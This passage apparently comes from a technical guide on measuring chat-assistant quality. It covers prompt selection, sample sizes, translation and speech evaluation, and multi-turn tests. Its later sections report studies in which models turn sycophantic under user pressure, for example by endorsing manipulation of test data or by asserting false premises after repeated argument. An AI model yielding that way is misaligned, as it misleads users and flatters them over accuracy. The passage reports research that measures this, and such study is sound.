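Some prompts separate the same two models far better than others. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama 2 70B, a weaker open model, on 30 Chatbot Arena prompts from each of several topics, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the time on game programming in Python, 58.3% on travel itineraries and 53.3% on film recommendations. With only 30 prompts per topic, the last two figures could each be off by 18 points. If the measured win rates are accurate, a developer would need about 1,760 judgments to detect GPT-4's lead on film recommendations, but only six to detect its lead on game programming.

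Developers can find informative prompts by looking for messages that the two systems answer differently. In *Which Prompts Make The Difference?*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) ranked prompts by how much the probabilities behind the two models' replies diverged, and showed raters the most divergent pairs first. Among the top 20% of prompts, ties fell by up to 54% compared with a random sample. If ties fell from 40% to 18%, the developer would need about a quarter fewer judgments, as long as the margin among the remaining choices stayed the same. That margin might shrink, because raters can split evenly over two very different replies. The models were also small, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, and some struggled to produce usable answers to certain kinds of prompt.

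Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, selected prompts by difficulty instead. They started with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena and had GPT-4 Turbo count how many of seven qualities each one had, such as specificity, complexity and the need for domain knowledge. They discarded prompts with fewer than six and drew 500 from the rest, spread over 250 topics. In the resulting benchmark, Arena-Hard, an LLM judge compares each model's replies with those of GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4.

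The Arena-Hard paper measured success by separability, the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. Among 20 models, Arena-Hard separated 87.4% of pairs and MT-Bench separated 22.6%. Some of that difference comes from sample size, because Arena-Hard has 500 prompts and MT-Bench has 160. Comparisons with random prompts from the same source are fairer. The table also gives an agreement score, which rises when the benchmark and human voters confidently rank a pair of models in the same order and falls when they confidently rank it in opposite orders.

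| Source of prompts | Separability, selected | Separability, random | Agreement, selected | Agreement, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 80.5% | 74.7%, 76.3% | 84.2% | 57.5%, 66.1% |
| Chatbot Arena, selected by Llama 3 70B | 84.4% | 68.9%, 64.4% | 86.0% | 55.8%, 58.1% |
| WildChat, a set of ChatGPT conversations | 86.7% | 75.6% | 88.6% | 36.4% |

Selecting prompts rather than drawing them at random raised separability by 4 to 20 points and agreement with people by more. Random prompts often separated the models too, but the rankings they produced matched the human ranking less well, possibly because style influences a judge more when both answers are correct.

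Style still influences results on hard prompts. When Li, Chiang and colleagues told Llama 3.1 70B to answer in as much detail as possible, its Arena-Hard score rose from 44.5 to 53.5. After they adjusted for length and formatting, the same instruction lowered the score from 41.7 to 39.8.

Harder prompts also require better raters. Chiang and colleagues had graduate students fact-check pairs of replies, which took three to five minutes per pair. Ordinary voters agreed with these experts 73% to 83% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. The researchers attributed most of the gap to voters' mistakes and missed factual errors. If moving to harder prompts lowers a rater's accuracy from 90% to 70%, it halves the margin measured from that rater's votes. Harder prompts then reduce the number of judgments needed only if they more than double the margin that a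 perfect rater would find.

### How quickly hard prompts wear out

How hard a prompt is depends on the models answering it. If the easy share of a prompt set rises from 30% to 70% as models improve, the required sample size grows more than fivefold, even if the margin on the remaining prompts stays the same. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a 2026 study of 60 benchmarks, calls the end point of this process saturation and defines it as the loss of reliable power to tell the best models apart.

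Arena-Hard came close to that point within two years. LMSYS (2024) released it in April 2024, and the top score in the paper by Li, Chiang and colleagues was 79.3%. By April 2026, Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, listed a top score of 98.11%. Wizwand doesn't list the judge or the benchmark version, so the two scores may not be strictly comparable.

Part of this saturation comes from the fixed opponent. Suppose one model beats GPT-4-0314 in 98% of comparisons and another in 97%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, their odds against it are 49 to 1 and about 32 to 1, so the first would beat the second 60% of the time (49/(49 + 32)). Detecting that lead takes 196 judgments in a direct comparison, but telling 98% from 97% against GPT-4-0314 takes about 3,800 judgments per model if the two samples are independent. A developer with two versions of one assistant should therefore compare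 them with each other.

Leaderboards that keep receiving new prompts can keep making their tests harder. LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024) reported that Llama 3 8B, which ranked close to GPT-4-0314 on English prompts overall, dropped well below it on the hard ones. By November 2025 the hard category contained about a third of all prompts, so Arena added an "expert" category with the most demanding 5.5%.

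LMArena's *Studying the Frontier*, based on data from December 2025, compares Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 on general and expert prompts. On general prompts they scored 1460 and 1465, a gap that would take about 38,000 judgments to detect. On expert prompts Opus 4.5 led by 1545 to 1440. That 105-point lead corresponds to a win rate of about 65%, which takes only 91 judgments to detect, although a developer would have to search through some 1,650 ordinary prompts to find that many expert ones. LMArena chose this pair as an illustration, and Opus 4.5 gained more on expert prompts than any other model, so expert prompts will widen the gap less for most pairs.

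Models still had room to improve on expert prompts in 2026. AI Engineer's *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (2026), an account of a talk by Peter Gostev that draws on Arena's data, lists satisfying expert users among the areas where models still fall short despite rising benchmark scores.

### Hard prompts and ordinary use

Selecting hard prompts makes a test less representative, because users also send easy ones. In a sample of 75,000 Chatbot Arena queries, 17.9% had six or more of the seven qualities that Li, Chiang and colleagues looked for, and they acknowledge that their criteria may favour technical subjects. The unselected prompts are not typical either, since Chiang and colleagues expected most of the site's users to be hobbyists and researchers.

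A ceiling effect can shrink a lead but cannot reverse it. If users had been evenly split on every prompt outside the expert 5.5%, Opus 4.5 would have led Grok 4.1 by about 6 points overall. Instead, it trailed by 5. Unless that small gap was noise, users slightly preferred Grok 4.1 on the other prompts, and a developer who tested only expert prompts would have missed this.

A developer can try to estimate a new version's win rate in ordinary use from its result on hard prompts. If it wins 60% of the time on hard prompts and they make up 30% of use, its overall win rate is 53%, provided that raters are evenly split on the easy ones. Checking that condition with forced choices takes enough extra judgments to cancel the reduction gained by testing only hard prompts. Easy prompts make up 70% of use, so a one-point error on them shifts the overall figure by 0.7 points. The most efficient division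 of judgments is 70% easy and 30% hard, the same as in ordinary use, and the test again needs about 2,180 judgments. Testing only hard prompts can show with fewer judgments whether retraining changed anything, but the developer needs a representative sample to estimate how often users will prefer the new version.

### When harder prompts don't help

If there is a ceiling effect, the margin should grow as the prompts get harder. Li, Chiang and colleagues found that the win rates of three pairs of models moved further apart as the number of qualities in the prompt increased. A developer can look for the same pattern by sorting messages into groups by difficulty before the test and calculating a win rate for each group.

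If the effect depends on earlier turns, no such pattern will appear, because every opening message then behaves like an easy one, however difficult it is. The share e is 1, so 1/(1 − e)² is undefined.

For the Lisbon trip, a developer could write a much harder opening message that gives the dates, the budget and the father's wheelchair, and asks for a complete plan with costs. Some assistants would forget the wheelchair by the time they planned Saturday, and a careful rater would notice. But an assistant that reads only the latest message would do as well as one that remembers the whole conversation, because the opening message contains everything it needs. Arena-Hard can't distinguish those two assistants either, because its makers removed all multi-turn conversations before selecting prompts.

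## The same systems judged in parts and as wholes

If an effect depends on earlier turns, raters should find it when they see more of the conversation. Researchers have tested this in translation, synthetic speech and dialogue by having raters judge the same systems on short pieces of output in one condition and longer stretches in another.

### Sentences and whole articles

In 2018, researchers at Microsoft reported that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. They had asked bilingual crowdworkers to score single sentences on a 100-point scale, and the average scores for human and machine translations did not differ significantly.

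In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) asked professional translators to choose between human and machine translations or call a tie. The translators judged the same translations as isolated sentences in one condition and as whole articles, averaging about eight sentences, in the other. One group saw the Chinese original and judged adequacy, or how well the English conveyed the original's meaning. Another group saw only the English and judged fluency.

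| Question | Unit | Machine | Tie | Human | Human share of untied choices | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Sentence | 103 | 19 | 86 | 45.5% | 0.244 |
| Adequacy | Article | 74 | 22 | 104 | 58.4% | below 0.05 |
| Fluency | Sentence | 66 | 36 | 106 | 61.6% | below 0.01 |
| Fluency | Article | 44 | 57 | 99 | 69.2% | below 0.001 |

The translators had no significant preference on adequacy when they judged single sentences, but they preferred the human versions when they judged whole articles. They preferred the human versions on fluency in both cases. The machine's share of fluency ratings fell from 32% for sentences to 22% for articles, but the human share did not rise, because more of the ratings were ties.

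Raters who see one sentence at a time can miss inconsistent names, as a six-sentence article about a new app shows. The human translator called the app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A translator with the Chinese sentence could tell that "Twitter" was wrong. The other two names might pass if they appeared alone, because they are a problem mainly in that they don't match, like the two hotel prices in the Lisbon conversation.

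### Testing the change directly

Testing whether the unit of judgment made a difference requires comparing the win rates for sentences and articles directly, because the article result can be significant and the sentence result non-significant even when the two rates are close. The human share on adequacy rose by 12.9 percentage points from sentences to articles. If all the ratings were independent, the standard error of that change would be 5.2 points, so the change is about 2.5 standard errors (p ≈ 0.013). The change in fluency, 7.6 points, is only 1.4 standard errors.

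The ratings were not independent, however. Four translators judged the same 50 articles for adequacy, so the 200 ratings cover only 50 texts. The sentence ratings come from just two of those translators. Läubli and colleagues had to discard the other two's because those translators had also judged the articles that some of the sentences came from.

Translators often disagreed about the same text:

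| Question | Unit | Same answer | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Sentence | 50% | 0.14 |
| Adequacy | Article | 49% | 0.13 |
| Fluency | Sentence | 45% | 0.13 |
| Fluency | Article | 55% | 0.32 |

Low agreement makes repeated ratings of the same text less redundant. If κ is a rough guide to the correlation between those ratings, the design effect is about 1.4 for the articles and 1.1 for the sentences. Adjusting for these effects reduces the change in adequacy from 2.5 to about 2.2 standard errors, but does not account for each translator's preferences.

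The two translators whose sentence ratings counted chose the human version in 45.5% of untied choices between sentences and 57.6% (49 of 85) between articles. That increase is almost as large as the overall one, but with fewer ratings it is only 1.9 standard errors. The other two translators chose the human version 56.3% of the time on sentences and 59.1% on articles. They may have remembered the articles when they judged the sentences, or they may have preferred the human translation from the start. Two people in each group are too few to tell which explanation is right.

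Even if the change is real, inconsistencies between sentences need not explain all of it. A rater who reads a whole article also has more chances to notice ordinary mistakes. Suppose neither translation has inconsistencies between sentences, and the human one would win 52.5% of choices between single sentences, which is just inside the 95% interval around the observed 45.5%. If raters weigh eight sentences equally and their errors are independent, the distance between the two versions on Thurstone's scale grows by a factor of √8, and the human version would win 57% of choices between articles, close to the observed 58.4%.

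A later count of errors suggests that such accumulation matters. Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020), in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, had a bilingual researcher classify the errors in 150 sentences. The machine translation had wrong words in 85 of them and the human translation in 51. Twelve machine-translated sentences and 6 human-translated ones had errors that only the wider context revealed and that fitted no other category. The machine translation also had wrong names in more sentences (30 against 16), and some of those errors were inconsistencies. In one article, it translated a festival's name as "2016 Ullambana Cultural Festival" in one sentence and "2016 Python Cultural Festival" in the next.

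These two explanations lead a developer to different tests. Collecting more judgments of single sentences will eventually reveal the difference if ordinary mistakes accumulate, but not if names change from one sentence to the next.

### What later translation studies found

The same 2020 paper repeated the experiment with a second professional translation, which the translation company had edited heavily for fluency. This time context did not help the human version on adequacy, where it won 57% of untied choices on sentences and 55% on articles. The editing had removed some content, and words were missing in 69 of the 150 sentences, compared with 37 in the first human translation and 56 in the machine translation. Showing raters more text therefore does not always favour the human translator.

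Graham, Haddow and Koehn (2019), in *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*, raised two other objections. First, half of Microsoft's test sentences had been translated into Chinese from English, which made them easier to translate back. Läubli and colleagues had already avoided this problem by using only articles written in Chinese. The second objection is that both studies counted repeated ratings of the same text as separate texts. Graham and colleagues calculated that a test on 55 articles would have only about 19% power to detect a difference like the one between the human translation and one of Microsoft's best systems, and that reaching 80% would take about 385 texts.

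They then had crowdworkers rate the translations again, scoring each sentence in its place in the article and giving each article an overall score. The table compares the results with Microsoft's original scores for sentences first written in Chinese.

| What raters scored | Different texts per system | Human | Machine | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated sentences (Microsoft's data) | 92 | 67.1 | 64.3 | 2.8 |
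| Sentences in context | about 880 | 80.3 | 76.5 | 3.8 |
| Whole articles | about 110 | 78.9 | 76.0 | 2.9 |

The gap between human and machine was about the same whether raters scored isolated sentences, sentences in context, or whole articles. It was statistically significant for sentences in context but not for whole articles, because there were about eight times as many sentences. The isolated sentences come from a different study with different raters, so the first row is not a strict control. But on this evidence, the number of texts scored affected significance more than the unit of judgment did.

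A developer who switches from judging single replies to judging whole conversations faces the same trade-off, because each judgment takes longer and the budget covers fewer. Graham and colleagues recommend having raters score each sentence with the article in view, which gives them context without reducing the sample as much.

A larger evaluation in 2019 at WMT, the yearly machine translation conference, showed a stronger pattern. According to Läubli and colleagues, the human translation from English into Czech scored 0.11 to 0.22 higher than one of the best systems on a standardised scale when raters judged single sentences. The difference was 0.24 for sentences in context and 0.39 for whole documents.

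Some of that growth may come from measuring the gap in standard deviations. A document's score averages over good and bad sentences, so document scores may vary less than sentence scores, which would make the same raw gap equal to more standard deviations. This seems to have happened in Graham and colleagues' data, where the raw gap was smaller for articles than for sentences in context (2.9 against 3.8) but the standardised gap was larger (0.13 against 0.11).

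*A comparison of translation performance between DeepL and Supertext* (2025) also found this pattern between two commercial translation systems. Each system did better than the other on a similar number of segments, but the difference between them was larger on whole documents. The paper attributes this to how much context each system uses.

### Synthetic speech

Developers of synthetic speech usually ask listeners to rate single sentences, even for voices that will read whole articles aloud. *Evaluating Long-form Text-to-Speech* (Clark, Silen and colleagues, 2019) compared this with rating paragraphs. The study used 103 news paragraphs, averaging three sentences each, and listeners rated how natural the speech sounded on a scale from 1 to 5.

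The average score of a paragraph's sentences correlated only weakly (0.30) with the paragraph's score. The highest-scoring sentence was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.35, which accounts for 12% of the variation between paragraphs. Paragraphs also scored lower than isolated sentences. Clark and colleagues suggest that listeners may judge a passage by the worst thing they hear, but the lowest-scoring sentence predicted the paragraph's score slightly less well than the highest-scoring one.

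These correlations compare paragraphs read by one synthetic voice. They don't show that sentence ratings would rank two voices wrongly, because averaging over many sentences removes much of the noise. Each recording had only eight ratings, and noise in both scores would lower the correlation even if listeners judged sentences and paragraphs the same way.

Clark and colleagues also played a sentence as context and asked listeners how well the next sentence followed it. A synthetic sentence scored higher than it did alone when it followed another synthetic sentence, and lower when it followed a recording of a real person. The software generated each sentence separately, so the context could not have changed how the sentence sounded. Listeners were apparently comparing its quality with that of the sentence they had just heard.

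Something similar could happen in a fixed-context test of chat assistants, where excellent prewritten replies might make the reply being tested look worse. In a forced choice, both assistants' replies follow the same history, so much of this effect should cancel out. The effect would be larger if raters scored each reply separately.

More recent work on speech has measured drift, the gradual change in a voice over a long passage. *A Comprehensive Objective Evaluation of Modern Text-to-Speech for Turkish* (2026) found that the OmniVoice family of systems performed fairly evenly on short and long utterances but was among the least stable over a whole passage. The study used automatic measures of voice identity and naturalness, so it does not show whether listeners would notice the drift.

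### Dialogue, turn by turn and as a whole

Smith and colleagues compared five methods of evaluating dialogue. Workers chose between two replies at every turn, scored each reply separately, scored a whole chat, compared two finished chats between a model and a person, or compared two "self-chats", in which a model plays both speakers.

Smith and colleagues used all five to compare BlenderBot 3B, a 2.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on conversations, with three other chatbots. These were the same model without a minimum reply length, a version with 90 million parameters, and a version without the fine-tuning. Each speaker had six turns, and the person's first message was always "Hi!".

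The choice between the first two replies was therefore a single-turn forced-choice preference test with one very easy prompt. The table shows how often workers preferred BlenderBot 3B.

| Opponent | First reply | Replies 2 to 6, average | Whole chats with people | Whole self-chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum length | 40% | 67% | 77% | 82% |
| 90 million parameters | 26% | 52% | 56% | 55% |
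| No fine-tuning | 70% | 82% | 70% | 66% |

Smith and colleagues report that win rates in the first turn or two are generally closer to 50%, and suggest that greetings give workers little to judge. On the preference question, however, two of the three first-reply results favoured the other model. BlenderBot 3B's 26% win rate against the smaller model is unlikely to be due to chance, even though each first-reply figure comes from only about 25 to 45 choices. BlenderBot 3B began its first reply with "Hi" or "Hello" much less often, and workers seem to have disliked that. A developer who tested only first replies would have concluded that the smaller model was better.

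BlenderBot 3B did better against the model with no minimum length as workers saw more. Its win rate rose from 40% on the first reply to 56% on the second, 67% on the third and 77% on whole chats. Its replies were longer on average, and Smith and colleagues think the difference in length was most obvious when workers saw two whole chats side by side.

Against the model that had no fine-tuning, however, BlenderBot 3B scored 93% on preference when people chose at every turn and 70% when they judged whole chats. On which model sounded more human, the scores were 93% and 54%. According to Smith and colleagues, the model without fine-tuning often gave replies that made little sense after the previous message. Someone in the conversation notices this at once, but someone reading a finished chat between other people may not.

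The 93% is the share of conversations in which BlenderBot 3B won most of the choices from the second reply on, so it is not directly comparable with the 70%, which comes from one vote per whole chat. BlenderBot 3B's average win rate over those choices was 82%. A model with an 82% chance of winning each of five independent choices will win at least three of them 96% of the time, so the scoring rule can account for the whole increase from 82% to 93%. The fairer comparison is 82% against 70%, or 80% against 70% with the first reply included. Choosing at every turn still gives the higher win rate, and it took about the same amount of paid time per comparison (5.7 hours against 6.0, on average).

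Smith and colleagues also chose the turns and the scoring rule to separate the models as much as possible. They dropped the first turn from the turn-by-turn choices and the first two turns from the reply scores. They expected BlenderBot 3B to be better and treated a higher win rate for it as a sign of a more sensitive method. Choosing the rule on the same data tends to exaggerate a method's sensitivity and may discard a real preference. Against the smaller model, BlenderBot 3B's average win rate was 48% over all six turns but 52% without the first, which changes the winner.

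No method was best for all three pairs. In the comparison with the smaller model, workers' end-of-chat scores separated the two models most clearly, with effective win rates of 60% to 66% depending on the question. Those scores were more closely related to workers' marks for later replies than for earlier ones, so a rating of a whole conversation may mostly reflect how it ended. Conversations of six turns per speaker are also too short to test an assistant's long-term memory.

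A win rate can vary from turn to turn without any trend. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025), participants chose between a person's reply and a language model's at each of 23 turns of one dialogue. Most preferred the person's reply at 20 of the turns, but the model's share ranged from 5% at turn 12 to 68% at turn 19, so the result of a single-turn test would have depended heavily on which turn was chosen. The model's share did not rise or fall significantly over the dialogue.

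### How sensitive whole-dialogue comparisons are

Li and colleagues compared their whole-dialogue method with separate ratings of whole conversations from earlier papers, but not with a single-turn test. When they showed workers two sets of dialogues by the same model, the workers' choices split close to 50–50 on all three questions tested.

The results on real pairs were mixed. Among models that discuss topics from Wikipedia, eight pairs differed significantly in which speaker was more engaging, compared with six using the earlier ratings. Among nine pairs of small-talk models, the earlier ratings showed significant differences on this question for five pairs, comparisons of chats with people for three, and comparisons of self-chats for all nine.

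The self-chats were more sensitive, but they also changed some winners. A Hugging Face model beat a simpler baseline in 55% of comparisons when both had talked to people, but in only 26% when each had talked to itself. Its self-chats quickly became unnatural, which people had apparently prevented by steering the conversation. The raters saw whole dialogues in both conditions, so the conversation partner can matter as much as the unit of judgment.

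### Adding earlier turns to the same request

TurnWise, the benchmark by Graf and colleagues, makes a smaller change by adding earlier turns on related topics to requests from AlpacaEval. The request comes either alone or at the end of a fixed conversation. In both cases, GPT-4.1 compares the reply with the one GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, gave to the request alone.

In the Olmo 3 experiment mentioned earlier, supervised fine-tuning (learning to imitate example replies) on 10,000 synthetic conversations raised the win rate from 10.0% to 24.1% at the end of conversations, but only from 23.9% to 25.1% on single messages.

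The single-turn gain of 1.2 points is well within sampling error. *RainbowPO* (2024), a paper on preference training, describes AlpacaEval as a fixed set of 805 instructions. At a win rate of about 24%, the standard error of one score is 1.5 points. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of their difference would be 2.1 points, so the gain is about 0.6 standard errors. Both models answered the same instructions, which should reduce the error somewhat, but the gain would be significant only if the two models' results on individual instructions had a correlation above about 0.9. That is unlikely when the replies are newly generated. Detecting a 1.2-point gain with 80% power would take about 20,000 instructions if the scores were independent.

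If every instruction has a matching conversation, the multi-turn gain of 14.1 points is 7.7 standard errors. The direct test is whether the gain was larger with context than without it. It was larger by 12.9 points, or about 4.6 standard errors, and the difference would still be about 3 standard errors if there were only 200 conversations. These figures are approximate because both benchmarks adjust win rates for length. They also don't include how much the scores would vary if the model were retrained.

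Since both models faced the same opponent, the Bradley–Terry model can roughly estimate how they would do against each other. The retrained model would win about 52% of the time on single messages and 74% at the end of conversations. A developer with 400 single-turn judgments would probably have missed the change, but would almost certainly have seen it with the same number of judgments made with context.

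In both tests, the judge compared two single replies rather than whole conversations. Giving the model some earlier turns before it replied was enough to reveal the effect.

The gain did not come only from training on longer conversations. Graf and colleagues also trained on a mixed set of 10,000 conversations and on the same set with each conversation cut to its first turn. They repeated the experiment with preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies.

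| Training | Single message | End of conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, original | 23.9 | 10.0 |
| Supervised, mixed conversations added | 25.6 | 20.7 |
| Supervised, same data cut to one turn | 25.5 | 16.9 |
| Preference tuning, no multi-turn data | 42.8 | 37.4 |
| Preference tuning, mixed conversations added | 44.9 | 38.7 |
| Preference tuning, same data cut to one turn | 50.1 | 38.6 |

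In supervised training, single-turn data alone produced about two thirds of the gain at the end of conversations. In preference tuning, single-turn data raised the single-message score by 7.3 points, about 2.9 standard errors, but raised the score at the end of conversations by only 1.2 points. The single-turn test therefore detected a change that the test with context did not. Adding context makes a test sensitive to different changes, so a developer who doesn't know what retraining changed needs both tests.

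Other single-turn tests also detected the supervised retraining. With the 10,000 synthetic conversations, the model's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 81.3 to 76.7, and its score on MMLU, a test of knowledge, fell from 66.7 to 61.4. The overall preference score did not show this change in the model's single replies.

GPT-4.1 was both the judge and one of the two models that wrote the training replies, so it may have favoured a model that had learned to write like it. But the judge compared single replies in both tests, so a general bias towards that style should have raised the single-message score too. The quality of the prewritten history seems to have mattered little. When Graf and colleagues replaced its assistant replies with ones by the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, the original model's score fell only from 10.0 to 9.4, and the score of the model trained on the mixed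 conversations fell only from 20.7 to 20.4.

A more serious limit is that every final request makes sense by itself, so an assistant that ignored everything except the latest message would do just as well at the end of a conversation as on a single message. TurnWise therefore mainly measures whether earlier turns disrupt a model's reply. A test of faithfulness across turns needs a final request that depends on what came before, as when the woman planning the Lisbon trip asks for a walk on Saturday and expects the assistant to remember the wheelchair.

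## Experiments that run whole conversations

A final request that depends on earlier turns tests whether an assistant remembers them, but in real use the assistant has written half of those turns itself. Own-history tests reproduce this by having the assistant write its own replies throughout the conversation, usually with a language model playing the user. Most of them also measure how well the assistant does on its first reply, or on the same task given in a single message, so readers can estimate how much a single-turn test would have detected.

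### Giving in under pressure

Sycophancy is undue agreement with the user, such as endorsing a false claim or giving unearned praise. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models for it in conversations with five user messages and five replies. The simulated user follows a written plan but reacts to what the assistant says. In one conversation, a user who is anxious about a performance review presses the assistant to justify manipulating test data. An LLM judge reads the whole conversation and scores it from 1 (a pass) to 4. Over 390 scenarios, the share of failed conversations ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

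The judge also quotes the sentence that shows the failure most clearly. If these sentences were spread evenly across the five replies, each reply would contain 20% of them. The first reply contained only 6%, and the share rose with every reply, to 31% in the fifth. Across the eight models, 47% of conversations failed, so the first reply contained the clearest failure in only about 3% of all conversations.

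If the 6% applies equally to both models, perfect raters would see sycophancy in about 3.9% of Gemini's first replies and 1.6% of Grok's. Grok would win 51.1% of comparisons, and distinguishing that from chance would take about 15,000 judgments. If the same raters compared whole conversations, Grok would win 69% of the time and 54 pairs would be enough.

The 6% figure probably understates how early failures begin, because each quote shows the clearest failure and a milder one may have come before it. Some of the pressure in the scenarios also arrives only in later messages, and an assistant can't abandon a position before it has taken one. Among failures that involved yielding to pressure, 2% of the quotes came from the first reply, compared with 17% among those where the assistant's initial judgment already leaned towards the user.

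The failure rates also don't measure how often ordinary users encounter sycophancy, because of how Pulipaka and colleagues chose their scenarios. They wrote two versions of each one, and if a DeepSeek model failed only one version, they kept that version.

Their judge also scored a second fault, which can be called coldness. A cold reply ignores or distorts what users say about their feelings and circumstances, or overrides their choices. Coldness tends to appear early, and more than a third of the quoted sentences came from the first reply. This matters for an experiment in which they gave all eight models a system prompt that put accuracy first. The first-reply figures in the table are estimates, calculated by multiplying each failure rate by the share of quotes from the first reply.

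| Fault | Whole conversation, original prompt | Whole conversation, accuracy prompt | First reply, original prompt | First reply, accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 47% | 9% | 2.8% | 0.5% |
| Coldness | 6% | 20% | 2.2% | 7.7% |

Over whole conversations, the accuracy prompt reduced sycophancy by 38 percentage points and increased coldness by 14. In first replies, it reduced sycophancy by about 2 points and increased coldness by more than 5. The sycophancy figures come from 390 scenarios and the coldness figures from a separate set of 110. But a developer who gave the two faults equal weight would choose the accuracy prompt based on whole conversations and the old prompt based on first replies.

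Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, had a simulated user argue with each model for up to 25 turns. The user holds a false belief, never gives it up, and must bring a new argument every turn. One set of 100 opening questions assumes something untrue, such as that stoplights detect cars by weight. Another 100 ask for advice based on a stereotype. A model "collapses" when it asserts the false belief as a general truth. The table gives the cumulative percentage of conversations in which each model had failed, including those where its first reply didn't state the correct position.

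| Model | False premise: reply 1 | By reply 5 | By reply 25 | Stereotype: reply 1 | By reply 5 | By reply 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 51 | 97 | 0 | 41 | 62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 | 50 | 92 | 0 | 30 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 | 42 | 74 | 0 | 9 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2 | 25 | 65 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

On the stereotype questions, all four models took the correct position in every first reply. A single-turn test would have rated Gemini and GPT-5.6 Terra equally correct, but Gemini later collapsed in 62% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Terra in 20%.

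Five replies are not always enough to predict longer conversations either. Claude and GPT-5.6 Terra differed by 9 points on stereotypes after five replies but by 1 point after 25. The compounding formula, which assumes a constant failure rate, doesn't accurately predict the later results from the first five replies. Claude had failed on 42% of the false premises by the fifth reply. If the same share of the remaining conversations had failed in each further block of five, the total would have reached 93% by reply 25, but it was 74%. Some questions were probably much harder to hold firm on than others, so those failed first. On stereotypes, the same calculation predicts no collapses for GPT-5.6 Terra.

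These models usually still had the right answer available. In 83% of the cases where DeepSeek gave in to a false premise, its written reasoning still contained the correct position. A good first reply shows that a model can produce the right answer, but not that it will keep giving it in later turns.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Conversations can also go wrong when the user is cooperative. Laban and Hayashi split about 600 complete instructions into pieces. One is an arithmetic problem about when Jay will have 60 snowballs, given how fast he makes them and how fast they melt. In the split version, the user starts with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and adds at most one fact per message.

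The experiment ran each instruction ten times on each of 15 models, over six kinds of task: writing code, querying databases, calling software tools, arithmetic, describing tables and summarising documents. On average, scores were 39% lower when the instruction arrived in pieces over several messages than when it arrived complete. Listing all the pieces in one message preserved 95% of the original score, so splitting the text had lost little information. Scores were lower in conversation even though models could make several attempts there and needed only one to be correct.

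For some pairs of models, the ranking reversed when the instructions came in pieces. On tool calls, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97.8 and Llama 3.3 70B scored 95.0 with complete instructions. With the same instructions in pieces, Gemini scored 36.3 and Llama 71.0. Comparing replies to the first piece would not have shown which model would do better, because that piece doesn't contain enough information to complete the task. But raters could have seen which model guessed instead of asking for details, and Laban and Hayashi identify early guesses as one cause of the later failures.

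They attribute most of the drop to unreliability. For each instruction, they define a model's aptitude as its 90th-percentile score over the ten runs, and its unreliability as the gap between its 90th and 10th percentiles. In conversation, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. Four of the six tasks are scored only as right or wrong. On these tasks, a model that solves an instruction in six runs out of ten has a 90th percentile of 100 and a 10th percentile of 0, so both its aptitude and its unreliability are 100. The aptitude result therefore shows that models could still solve most of the problems some of the time, but not that they solved them as often as before.

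A follow-up experiment suggests that the models' own replies were part of the problem. When the user repeated every piece of the instruction in a final message, GPT-4o's average score on four tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6, but it scored 90.9 when given the same list of pieces with no earlier conversation. The length of the conversation was not the main cause, since in a smaller test with 31 instructions, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became unreliable even when the instruction came in only two pieces.

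All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier. *SeDT* (Setti, Rachapudi and colleagues, 2026) reused three of the tasks to test a method of labelling earlier messages by relevance. The method improved scores in all nine combinations of model and task. But the three models tested were all among the original 15, so the results do not show whether newer models also lose 39%.

Results for newer models on related tasks are mixed. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), models question a patient for up to 20 turns and then give a diagnosis. Their accuracy was 13 to 39 percentage points lower than when they read a complete record, a relative drop of roughly half. Kimi-K2.5 did best at 42%, although its questions covered only 14% of the information the benchmark tracks. Much of the drop may come from facts the models never asked for, whereas Laban and Hayashi's simulated user always had every fact ready to supply.

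### Diagnoses and the first objection

*Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on multiple-choice medical questions, giving them all the information at the start and changing only how it presented the possible answers. The model first chose between the correct answer and one wrong one. If it chose correctly, the next message suggested another wrong answer and asked whether it wanted to switch. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on difficult cases from a medical journal. The last column counts only conversations in which the model stayed correct throughout.

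| Model | All options at once | One suggestion at a time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78.5 | 76.2 |
| GPT-4o | 69.2 | 52.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.2 | 37.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 61.3 | 60.2 |

The newest of these models lost very little. Llama led Qwen by 6 points on the single question, but Qwen led by 22 points in conversation.

Across all 17 models, the average loss was 13.5 points on these cases and 16.4 on MedQA, a set of exam-style questions. Three sizes of Qwen 3 account for more than half of the MedQA loss, and without them the average is 7.6 points. These three models stayed correct in about 6% of conversations on MedQA and about 13% on the other two sets, almost exactly the rates expected if they had chosen at random between sticking and switching four times on MedQA and three times on the others. They may have been unable to handle the "stick or switch" format rather than yielding to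 suggestions.

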